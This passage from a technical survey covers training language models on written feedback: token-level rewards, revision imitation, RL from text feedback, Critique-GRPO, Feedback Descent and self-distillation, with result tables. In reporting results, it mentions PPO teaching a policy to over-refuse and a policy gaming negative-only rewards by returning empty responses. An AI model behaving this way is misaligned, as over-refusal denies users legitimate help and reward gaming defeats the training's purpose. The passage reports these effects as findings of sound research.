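For $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and a reward 20 tokens before the end, the factor is $0.95^{-20}$, or 2.8. The arithmetic is right, but the factor comes entirely from the discounting. With $\gamma\lambda = 1$ it is 1 at any distance, and with 0.95 and a gap of 79 tokens it is 57. The "three times" figure therefore depends on the choice of 20 tokens and does not measure the quality of the feedback.

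The assumption about the value network also matters. An accurate network already lowers its prediction at "rises", so both ways of assigning the reward give identical advantages when $\gamma = 1$ and the feedback on each token depends only on the text so far.

Local rewards have a benefit even without discounting. When the value network is uninformative and $\gamma\lambda = 1$, a penalty at "rises" affects that word and everything before it, but not sentences 3 and 4. The same penalty at the end affects all 80 tokens. The paper's formula does not capture this benefit because its final reward includes only the feedback on token $t$ and later tokens.

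### Corrections learned from preference pairs

A reward model can also produce rewards for individual tokens without critiques. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, AAAI 2025) trains a reward model on ordinary preference pairs. The model learns to turn the rejected response into the chosen one, and to copy the chosen response unchanged.

The method scores a new response by comparing it with the reward model's version. Each token before the first difference earns +1. From that point on, the reward model predicts each token from the ones before it in the response, and the actual token earns 0 if it matches the prediction and −1 if it doesn't.

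In the best case, the reward model copies the boiling answer up to "air pressure" and then writes "falls". Everything before "rises" earns +1, "rises" earns −1, and the true sentences after it earn 0. But the two responses in a preference pair often differ in nearly every word. If the reward model opens with "Water does boil sooner", the first token of the boiling answer already counts as a departure. Harmless differences in wording then earn −1, because the scores measure distance from a preferred text rather than error.

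Zhou and colleagues ran the control that Text2Grad lacks. They trained one policy on the token scores and another on their sum, paid at the end. GPT-4 then compared each policy with the model before reinforcement learning:

| Win rate | Ordinary PPO | Scores summed at the end | Scores at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries, 2B | 61% | 80% | 83% |
| Dialogue summaries, 7B | 54% | 78% | 81% |
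| Safe answers, 2B | 59% | 71% | 88% |
| Safe answers, 7B | 60% | 64% | 81% |

On summaries, most of the gain came from the new reward model providing a better scalar reward, and assigning its scores to individual tokens added only three points. On safety, assigning scores to tokens mattered much more. Ordinary PPO taught the 7B policy to refuse, and its helpfulness score fell from −2.7 to −12.2. It fell to −8.2 with the summed scores and only to −4.0 with the token scores. A refusal differs from a useful answer at many tokens, but a single safety score may not penalize it at all.

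Training required both positive and negative rewards. When Zhou and colleagues used only the negative scores, the 7B policy returned an empty response in 86% of cases, because that left no tokens to penalize.

### Comments about places the agent never went

*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) tested feedback written by people, though on simple simulated tasks instead of language models. In the main experiment, an agent took ten steps across a 5-by-10 grid containing furniture. The 26 participants could see the path it was supposed to follow, and they wrote a comment after each attempt. GPT-4o used the comment, the agent's route and the positions of the furniture to label individual squares as good or bad. A reward model combined the labels, and the agent used the result to plan its next route.

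After four comments, the agent followed the path exactly in 25.5% of runs. It did so in 25.0% of runs with true labels for every visited square, and in 0% with choices between two routes. Labels derived from comments were correct 70.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for labels derived from choices. Labels derived from a choice have to apply one verdict to every square where the two routes differ.

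This success depended on telling people how to write their comments. Without instructions, participants wrote comments such as "follow the gray path until you reach the star", although neither GPT-4o nor the agent had information about where the path or the star was. With these comments, the success rate was 0%, and the agent's average error was statistically indistinguishable from that of an agent that learned from choices. The instructions were to refer to particular steps or pieces of furniture and to avoid comparisons with earlier attempts.

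A comment such as "Go above the clock" can also assign a reward to a square the agent has never visited, while scores apply only to the steps it took. After one comment, the agent's error fell by 42%, more than with true labels. In a Rubik's cube task, ten comments were enough for the agent to produce an orange X on one face, while an agent trained on a hand-written reward got stuck with three of the X's five squares right.

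Applied to the boiling answer, this would mean rewarding "air pressure falls" before the policy had ever written it. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues leave language models to future work. Extending the approach to them is a large step because an agent on a grid of 50 squares can plan a route to any square, whereas a policy that almost never writes "falls" will almost never receive the reward for it.

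### What reaches the policy

RM-NLHF and its successors use critiques to produce a better scalar. Their judges may identify exactly what is wrong with a particular sentence, but GRPO still applies one advantage to the whole answer. Text2Grad and sequence-to-sequence reward modeling give a language model local rewards, but only Text2Grad derives them from critiques. Zhou and colleagues' safety results are the best evidence here that localizing rewards helps in itself, but they involve no written feedback.

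None of these language-model methods gives the policy the correction, although the judge often writes it down. RM-NLHF's critiques proved useful when another model could read them. Wang and colleagues gave an editing model two responses and a critique, and told it to change only what the critique called for. On the programming test HumanEval+, the edited answers were right 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the verdict-only judge's.

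## Revising a response with feedback and learning from the revision

A model that can read a critique can usually act on it. Given the boiling answer and the comment "air pressure falls with altitude", it can write a *revision* that corrects the mistake. Unlike a score, the revision contains the words the policy should have written. If the policy gives "falls" a probability of only 1%, penalizing "rises" barely raises the logit of "falls", but training the policy to imitate the revision raises it by 0.99.

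Training can teach a model to imitate a revision or reinforce the revision with a reward. A system can also keep the revised text without changing the model's weights.

### Imitating the revision

Two papers from March 2023, by overlapping teams, used imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts.

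1. **Comment.** A model summarizes a post, and a person describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
2. **Revise.** The model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five revisions.
3. **Select.** The model judges which revision follows the comment best.
4. **Imitate.** Fine-tuning teaches GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone, without the comment.

People commented on 5,000 summaries. Evaluators then compared each system's summaries with human-written ones:

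| Source of the summary | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Model that wrote the first drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 | 50.8% |

The first four figures have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so ILF's lead over training on human summaries is uncertain. The last row comes from a separate evaluation. Choosing the best of 64 first drafts with an ordinary reward model also beat every fine-tuned model, so comparisons were at least as useful as comments here, and combining them worked best.

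Some of the improvement did not depend on the comments. Evaluators preferred revisions to the first drafts 59.4% of the time when the model tried again without a comment and 63.9% when it had one. Selecting the best of five revisions raised the figure to 69.1%, but even the selected revisions addressed the comment's main point in only 57.4% of cases. Models of the time found it hard to follow comments. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to delete particular words from a sentence, the largest succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the next largest in 8.2%.

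*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used short Python problems that a 6-billion-parameter model had failed in all 30 attempts. In one, the program added up the three smallest numbers in a list when it should have added up the three smallest positive numbers. A person pointed out that it should ignore zero and negative numbers, and one extra line fixed it.

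The researchers trained one copy of the model to make such repairs, using 44 human examples. It then used people's comments on 128 other programs to repair 78 of those programs. A second copy, trained on those 78 repairs, solved 36% of test problems on the first attempt, up from 26%. Training on repairs written by people gave 33%, and training on the dataset's reference solutions gave 22%. When InstructGPT wrote both the comments and the repairs, the result was 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt.

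Chen and colleagues count 122 feedback comments. Including the 50 that led to no working repair, the total was 172, which is still very few. The test had only 100 problems, so the gap between 36% and 33% means little, but the gap between human and InstructGPT feedback is harder to dismiss. Human comments covered an average of 1.8 bugs, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's, and 14% of InstructGPT's comments contained no correction even though all the programs were wrong.

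Surprisingly, a model can learn more from revisions written by a model than from correct solutions written by people. Chen and colleagues suggest that the revisions are closer to what the model would already write, so learning from them takes smaller changes to its weights. Scheurer and colleagues expected the same for summaries but found that fine-tuning on revisions moved GPT-3 further from its starting point than fine-tuning on human summaries. Their revisions came from a different version of GPT-3 than the one they fine-tuned, which may explain this result.

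### Why the first attempt has to improve

Song and colleagues use revisions in reinforcement learning, in a setting they call RL from Text Feedback (RLTF). The policy answers a prompt $x_0$ with a first attempt $y_0$, and a judge writes a critique $c_0$. The policy then writes a revision $y_1$ in response to a longer prompt $x_1$, which contains $x_0$, $y_0$ and $c_0$. Both attempts receive a reward.

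Once the model is in use, there is usually no critique, and people want a good answer the first time. The policy therefore has to learn from feedback to avoid mistakes before anyone points them out. Maximizing the total reward of the first attempt and the revision doesn't guarantee this, because the policy can raise the total just by getting better at following critiques. On a maze puzzle called Shortest Path, GRPO training on both attempts raised the accuracy of revisions to 84%, but first attempts reached only 38%, the same as with ordinary GRPO without critiques.

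### Training the first attempt on the second

The first of Song and colleagues' two methods, self-distillation, treats the revision as an answer to the original prompt. Its update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\right]$$

The policy generates $y_1$ with the critique in its context, but the update makes $y_1$ more likely when the critique is absent. Ordinary GRPO training on both attempts runs at the same time.

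The choice of baseline for the advantage $A$ matters a great deal. GRPO would compare each revision's reward with the average reward of the revisions, so the training signal would weaken as the critiques improve. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and the critiques make all eight revisions right. Every revision's reward then equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the eight correct answers. If each revision succeeds with a probability of 95%, all eight are right in 66% of groups.

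Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead:

$$A_i = r_i - b$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of revision $i$, and $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts at the same prompt.

In the example, each revision now gets an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = +0.75$. Averaged over many groups, the advantage equals the improvement from the critiques, so the push to imitate revisions fades as the first attempts approach the revisions in quality. Subtracting only the reward of the revision's own first attempt would also avoid the problem, but it usually adds noise and gives no credit to a revision whose first attempt was already right.

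A further complication is that the revisions come from the wrong distribution. A policy that has read the critique writes answers it would rarely produce unprompted. The standard correction multiplies each update by an importance weight:

$$w = \pi(y_1 \mid x_0) \,/\, \pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$$

With this weight, the average update is exactly the policy gradient for first attempts. But each probability is a product over all the tokens of the revision, so small differences multiply. On AIME problems, the two probabilities differed by about 14% per token on average, which compounds to a factor of around $10^{62}$ over roughly 1,100 tokens. Nearly every revision would have almost no effect on the update, and a very rare one would dominate it.

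Training remained unstable even when the weights were limited to a narrow range, so Song and colleagues dropped them. Without them, the update is biased towards whatever the critique made likely, which could include claims the policy cannot derive on its own. In their tests, this bias did less harm than the noise. Self-distillation also beat imitating only the correct revisions, which is close to what ILF does and provides no signal from failed revisions.

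### Predicting the critique

The second method, feedback modeling, doesn't use the revision as a target. It shows the policy its own answer and trains it to predict the critique, as an extra task alongside GRPO on both attempts:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)\right]$$

$J$ is the expected total reward, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the extra task, set to 0.2. For the boiling answer, the policy would learn to write "air pressure falls with altitude" as a comment on its own mistake. Because the same weights produce its answers, this may make the fact easier for the policy to use when it answers, although the training objective doesn't require it to do so.

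The main attraction is that the model can learn from a critique even when every attempt fails. If the policy solves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems, estimating the direction of improvement from rewards takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rollouts. On one puzzle in the experiments, the initial success rate was 0.1%, which implies about 1,000 rollouts. Every critique, by contrast, provides a training target for each of its tokens. Song and colleagues also prove, for a simplified policy early in training, that predicting critiques changes parts of the model's internal representation that sparse rewards barely affect. They don't prove that these changes improve the answers.

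A policy trained this way can also criticize its own answers after training. Over up to five rounds of self-criticism and revision, it improved more than policies trained on rewards alone, and most of the gain came in the first few rounds.

### Results of RL from Text Feedback

The policy was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table gives the accuracy of first attempts without any critique, except for LitBench, where a model grades stories from 1 to 10.

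| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 (DAPO training) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath training) | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
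| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

On two of the logic puzzles, the new methods more than doubled GRPO's accuracy. Gains in mathematics were much smaller, and on AIME they were less than one problem out of 30. Song and colleagues point out that the training and test puzzles are very similar, while the training and test problems in mathematics differ more.

Two-attempt GRPO improved first attempts only on Binary Matrix, where the task is to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest 0. It reached 0.950, nearly as good as the new methods. One possible reason is that a single procedure solves every grid, so a policy that learns it while revising can also use it on first attempts. Special training objectives may therefore be unnecessary when a critique teaches a general procedure.

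To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did clearly worse with this change on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500. For two-attempt GRPO, the change made little difference to first attempts on Knights and Knaves, as one would expect if that method hardly internalizes critiques there.

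This shows that the text of the critiques helped, but some critiques may have effectively given the policy a stronger model's solution. In one Shortest Path example, the policy answered that the maze was impossible, and the critique listed every cell of a valid route, so the revision only had to copy it. Song and colleagues didn't compare their methods with training the policy on the judge's own solutions, which would have shown how much the critique format adds. They also used no human feedback, and they expect real feedback to need filtering because it is noisier.

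### Adding revisions to GRPO

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which every rollout fails. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions after reinforcement learning. When they told the model only that its answer was wrong, it found a correct solution to 7% of these questions. Adding the right final answer to the feedback didn't help, but with a step-by-step critique the model solved 55%.

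Their method, Critique-GRPO, brings such revisions into training:

1. The policy samples several answers, and a reward system scores and critiques them.
2. If all of them are wrong, the policy revises each answer using its critique.
3. A few revisions, correct ones first, join the original answers in one group with a shared average.

If seven first attempts fail and one revision succeeds, the revision gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Ordinary GRPO would have given every attempt an advantage of zero. As in self-distillation, the policy learns to give the revision as an answer to the original question. A *shaping* function gives extra weight to words in the revision to which the policy assigns a low probability, such as "falls" at 1%.

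The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by length or standard deviation.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, right or wrong only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, with the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
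| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

More detailed critiques gave better results, but retrying after being told only "incorrect" produced over 40% of the gain over Dr. GRPO. An ablation on the smaller model also suggests that critiques alone did little. Adding revisions to the training group raised the average by 0.6 points, choosing better revisions by 0.7, and shaping by 3.1. Shaping requires revisions, so the critiques contributed to that last gain, but how training used the critiques apparently mattered more than having them.

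The averages also depend heavily on small tests. Critique-GRPO gained 4.4 points over Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, but more than four fifths of that gain came from eleven extra correct answers on two competitions, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The improvement on Qwen3-8B is better supported, because it held up with other sources of critiques. When the model criticized its own answers, it averaged 68.1%, almost the same as with critiques from a separate model. With revisions by a weaker model, it averaged 65.6%, still above GRPO, so copying from a stronger model can't explain the gain in either case.

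Zhang and colleagues also argue theoretically that critiques reduce the search needed to find a solution, using a learning-theory measure called the transfer eluder dimension. As a comparison, they ran GRPO to the end and only then fine-tuned the model on revisions of its remaining failures. This reached 43.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, so mixing in revisions during GRPO seems to have helped.

### How a revision assigns credit

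None of these methods marks the faulty word, yet a revision can locate it. Suppose the revised boiling answer differs from the original only in having "falls" instead of "rises". Training then raises the probability of the revision and lowers that of the original by equal amounts, as DPO does when it treats the two as a pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x_0)$$

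Up to "air pressure", both answers have the same words in the same context, so the two terms cancel exactly. At the next word, raising "falls" and lowering "rises" together push the logit of "falls" by +1, "rises" by −1 and every other word by 0, whatever their current probabilities. After that, the contexts differ by only one word, so the terms nearly cancel again. The resulting update is very close to the ideal one and requires no token-level labels.

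Imitation alone is less precise because it raises the probability of every word in the revision. It pushes hardest on words the policy was unsure about, even if the critique had nothing to do with them. The correct word "cooler", which had a probability of 50%, would get a push of +0.50. Self-distillation and Critique-GRPO also penalize failed first attempts, but generally by a different amount than they reinforce the revision, so the pushes on words that appear in both only partly cancel.

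Needless rewriting makes the correction harder to learn. If the revision begins "Water does boil sooner", the two answers differ starting at the first token. Training then raises the probability of every word in the new version and lowers the probability of every word in the old one, including those in three true sentences. The training signal still contains the correction, but separating it from changes of style requires averaging over many examples.

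Chen and colleagues guarded against this by asking people to make as few edits as possible and discarding repairs that changed at least half of the program. Song and colleagues instead prompted for a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique or the earlier attempt, because the revision has to make sense as a first answer.

In one of their mathematics examples, the first attempt took 36 steps and went wrong only in adding up numbers at the end. The revision corrected the sum but also cut the solution to 8 steps, so the update would reinforce brevity and new wording along with the right addition. In a Knights and Knaves example, the revision has 14 steps that mostly restate the puzzle, followed by the correct answer with no real derivation. It receives full reward, and self-distillation makes the whole response more likely.

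Some rewriting is unavoidable, because a wrong step early in a proof can invalidate everything after it and a patched solution may read oddly. These studies don't compare minimal edits with free rewrites of the same answers, so it is unclear how much minimal edits would improve training. Hübotter and colleagues' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, avoids the problem by rescoring the tokens of the original attempt instead of generating a revision.

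### Keeping the improvement as text

A revision can be useful without any training. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, improve a piece of text, such as a prompt, a program or the description of a molecule, and never change the model's weights. Their method repeats the following loop, for up to 1,000 rounds in the longest experiments:

1. A language model reads the best version so far and all the feedback collected to date, and writes a new version.
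2. An evaluator compares the new version with the best one, and explains which is better and what to improve.
3. The explanation joins the collected feedback whichever version wins.
4. If the new version wins, it becomes the best version.

The name refers to gradient descent because a comment such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body" suggests a direction for the next edit, while a bare preference does not. The comparison in step 2 keeps a revision based on a bad comment from replacing a good version.

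In the main experiment, the text described molecules that might bind to one of six proteins. A simulation called docking estimated how strongly each molecule binds, with more negative values meaning stronger binding. The score to maximize was

$$s = -\text{docking} - 10 \times (1 - \text{drug-likeness})$$

Stanford AI Lab gives an example of two molecules that score 5.0 and 4.2. Unlike the scores, the detailed feedback shows that the first is more drug-like, that the second binds better, and that the first lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps the second bind. An obvious next step is to add that group to the first molecule.

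| Method | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| REINVENT (reinforcement learning) | 8.90 |
| Best specialized method (GP-BO) | 9.46 |
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| The same loop, told only which molecule is better | 8.17 |
| The same loop, with comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

On average, REINVENT needed 3.8 times as many docking calls as Feedback Descent. For three of the six proteins, Feedback Descent found a molecule that scored higher than any in a database of 260,000. The language model's knowledge of chemistry, which REINVENT lacked, can't fully explain this advantage, because the same model did worse than REINVENT when it was told only which of two molecules was better. The result shows that adding comments to these comparisons helps, but Lee and colleagues didn't test the loop with numerical scores alone, so it's unclear whether comments work better than precise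 scores.

Other methods of this kind differ mainly in what they keep from earlier rounds. TextGrad edits the latest version using only the latest critique, and averaged 7.89 in the same test. GEPA and AlphaEvolve keep a population of versions and develop the better ones. On four tasks that involved improving prompts for Qwen3-8B, Feedback Descent and GEPA each came first on two, and both beat GRPO on all four with the same number of rollouts.

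Song and colleagues reached a very different result. In their comparison, Feedback Descent wrote a better prompt for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and GRPO changed its weights:

| Task | Before | Feedback Descent | GRPO, one attempt | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.373 | 0.802 |
| MATH500 (DAPO training) | 0.376 | 0.415 | 0.526 | 0.548 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 8.25 | 6.83 | 8.80 |

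The comparison was unequal because Song and colleagues had to rebuild Feedback Descent from its description, ran it for only five rounds, and gave it 200 puzzles, while the other methods had 19,800. They say more examples didn't help much. The pattern also makes sense, because a model can immediately follow a prompt that describes what a judge likes in a story, but an instruction is unlikely to make a small model good at tracking who is lying among five people, which takes practice.

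### When text is the better place for a lesson

Revising the text is the natural choice when the goal is a particular result to keep, such as a program or a molecule written as a string. One excellent molecule is enough, even if the model couldn't produce another one unaided.

Lessons that should carry over to new prompts can be stored as text if the model can act on them once it reads them, such as "air pressure falls with altitude" or "this customer wants prices in euros". Storing a lesson this way takes one comment instead of many rollouts, and a person can read, correct or delete it later. It also works for models whose weights the user can't change. Stanford AI Lab adds that new training can overwrite what a model already knows, because its knowledge is spread across shared weights, while a written note leaves the rest intact.

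Storing lessons in the weights works better than keeping them as notes in the prompt for skills, and for lessons that apply so widely that adding them to every prompt would be wasteful. A long list of notes also takes up space, and the notes can contradict each other. Song and colleagues say context limits are a problem for long exchanges of feedback and suggest summarizing them, which would again discard detail.

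## Conditioning the model on feedback

A comment improves a model's answers only while it stays in the prompt. *Self-distillation* transfers the improvement to the model's weights. One model serves as both the *student*, which sees only the user's prompt, and the *self-teacher*, which also sees the feedback. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the self-teacher's. RL from Text Feedback does this with revised responses. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026, instead rescores the response the student has already written. Another approach, the feedback-conditional policy, keeps feedback in the prompt permanently and prompts the model for a response that would earn praise.

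### Rescoring the original response

SDPO turns feedback into an update in five steps:

1. **Sample.** The policy answers a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, which receives feedback $f$.
2. **Add the feedback.** A longer prompt contains the question, the feedback and an instruction to answer correctly.
3. **Rescore.** The same model reads the longer prompt followed by the original response, and computes the probability of each token again. This is quick because the model generates no new text.
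4. **Compare.** The log ratio of the new and old probabilities becomes the advantage of token $v$ at position $t$:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

5. **Update.** Training raises the probability of tokens with higher advantages and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose the feedback on the boiling answer is "air pressure falls with altitude". With invented probabilities, the advantages might be:

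| Word | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "falls", which the model did not write | 70% | 97% | +0.33 |
| "rises", which it wrote | 20% | 1% | −3.00 |
| "cooler", in sentence 4 | 50% | 52% | +0.04 |

GRPO gave every word of this answer an advantage of −0.20, while SDPO singled out the mistake and also gave an advantage to the word that should replace it.

The loss adds up the differences between the student and the self-teacher over the whole response:

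$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, is zero only if the two distributions match. The stop-gradient, sg, holds the self-teacher fixed during the update. Without it, training could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore feedback. If we treat the example's remaining words as one token whose probability drops from 10% to 2%, the divergence at that position is 0.53. The update then pushes the logit of "falls" by +0.60, "rises" by −0.49 and the remaining words by −0.11.

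The correction is much weaker if the student gives the right word a very low probability. Suppose the student gives "rises" 90%, "falls" 1% and other words 9%, while the self-teacher gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. The push on "falls" is then only +0.07, because this loss weights each word by the student's own probability. Swapping the two distributions, to get $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$, would raise the push to +0.89, which is close to the effect of imitating a revision. Hübotter and colleagues found training more stable with a symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but in this example it gives a push of only +0.02.

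### What the feedback added

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 recent programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. The feedback came from error messages, failed tests and any correct attempt in the same group of rollouts. SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generations. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers written by the self-teacher raised accuracy to only 42.7%.

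SDPO uses more information than GRPO and gives each token its own advantage. To separate these effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each response and gave every token the average. This version still beat GRPO, so the extra information helped even without finer credit assignment. The full version did better still, so giving each token its own advantage also helped. The averaged version can also give different advantages to rollouts that all failed, whereas GRPO gives them all zero, and this may explain part of its lead over GRPO.

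The kind of feedback mattered as well:

| Feedback in the self-teacher's prompt | Accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A correct attempt by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, SDPO reached a slightly lower accuracy than GRPO eventually did, so its lead over GRPO depended on combining error messages with successful attempts. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt hurt performance because it biased the self-teacher towards repeating that attempt.

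For science questions and tool use, the environment returned only pass or fail, so successful attempts were the only feedback. After five hours of training, SDPO beat GRPO in seven of ten comparisons. Its largest lead was in chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, at 80.0% against 57.5%. GRPO did better in biology with both models (59.9% against 56.8% for Qwen3-8B, and 55.8% against 52.8% for Olmo3) and in tool use with Olmo3 (65.0% against 62.1%). None of the feedback in these experiments came from people.

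SDPO can also help before the self-teacher can solve a problem. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on one very hard programming problem at a time, allowing up to 2,750 attempts. SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. At the start, the self-teacher failed every attempt at most of the hard problems in the study, but its judgments of individual tokens were apparently still good enough to guide the search. There were only nine very hard problems, and at least one of the methods had solved each of them.

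### Weak models and unstable teachers

SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It barely beat GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A weighted average of the two methods' advantage estimates worked better than SDPO alone on the 0.6B model but slightly worse on larger ones.

Developers can estimate the benefit before training by comparing the accuracy of the student and the self-teacher. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) makes this comparison for six kinds of added context on LiveCodeBench. For Qwen3-8B, each percentage point of the self-teacher's initial lead corresponded to about 1.5 points of final improvement, and a linear fit explained 95% of the variation. For Olmo3, the figure was about 0.7 points, so developers need to calibrate the rule separately for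 each model family.

The self-teacher also has to change slowly. If it always used the student's latest weights, training eventually diverged, and accuracy never exceeded 36.1%. Freezing the self-teacher gave 48.8%, and letting it follow the student gradually gave 49.3% or 50.6%, depending on the method.

A more basic limitation is that SDPO's advantages are biased relative to expected reward. GRPO's average update points towards responses that score higher, while SDPO's points towards whatever the model would produce with the feedback in its context. If someone wrongly insisted that air pressure rises with altitude, and this feedback swayed the model's predictions, SDPO would make the correct word less likely, with no reward term in its loss to counteract the change.

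### When the self-teacher sees a solution

Much of the later research gives the self-teacher a complete solution instead of comments on the student's attempt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested SDPO this way on mathematics. SDPO lowered one reasoning model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, whereas GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%.

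Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of words that express uncertainty, such as "wait" and "maybe". On 100 problems, the model used 182 such words per answer on its own, but only 9 with a full solution in its prompt. A model that can see the solution has little need to double-check its work, but a student model without the solution still does. They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view, and its AIME score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. After fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without the solution, the score was 51.0%. The second set of answers was about six times as long, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hedging from that of length.

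SDPO's answers in science and tool use were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, which Hübotter and colleagues considered an advantage. Kim and colleagues argue that short, confident reasoning is enough when training and test problems are similar, but that unfamiliar problems more often require the model to detect its own errors.

*Privileged information*, meaning anything only the teacher sees, also creates a mathematical problem. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proves that the student can never fully match a teacher whose predictions depend on it. Let $R$ be the hidden information and $q_R$ the teacher's distribution for the next token $Y_t$. With the teacher-to-student KL divergence, the best student $p$ is the average of $q_R$ over all possible $R$, and the remaining loss is

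$$\min_p \mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_R \,\|\, p)\big] = I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t}) > 0$$

Suppose half of the reference solutions begin with "Air" and half with "Water", and the teacher always copies the first word. The best student assigns each word a probability of 50%, which leaves a loss of one bit. Yet every update still pushes it towards whichever word is in the reference. According to the paper, performance peaks early and then declines, and trained models sometimes refer to a solution that is not in their prompt. *CEPO* (2026) found that SDPO and a similar method fell below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

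Short factual critiques should cause less of this trouble. The student can learn that air pressure falls with altitude and apply that fact without seeing the critique again, which it can't do with an arbitrary choice of one opening among many.

### Feedback that follows the student's answer

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared critiques with reference solutions. To write each critique, a larger model checked a mathematical answer against a reference solution, copied the correct steps word for word, corrected the first wrong one and continued from there. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, then trained with either the critique or a reference solution in the self-teacher's prompt. Average accuracy was 35.8% with critiques, 30.6% with reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO.

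The token advantages suggest why. With a reference solution, nearly every token got a negative advantage, even in a fully correct answer, because the self-teacher assigned higher probability to the reference's wording. With a critique that copied the correct steps, those steps got positive advantages, and the strongly negative advantages were concentrated around the error.

When the critic wrote "This step is correct" without copying the step, the correct tokens got negative advantages again. The sharp credit assignment therefore depends partly on a language model's tendency to repeat text from its prompt. For the boiling answer, the best feedback might be the whole answer with "rises" changed to "falls". A brief comment could also lower the probability of harmless wording elsewhere in the answer.

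The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best result over several checkpoints. Their self-teacher also used Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes out extended reasoning before answering. The student did not, and this difference alone can produce large gains.

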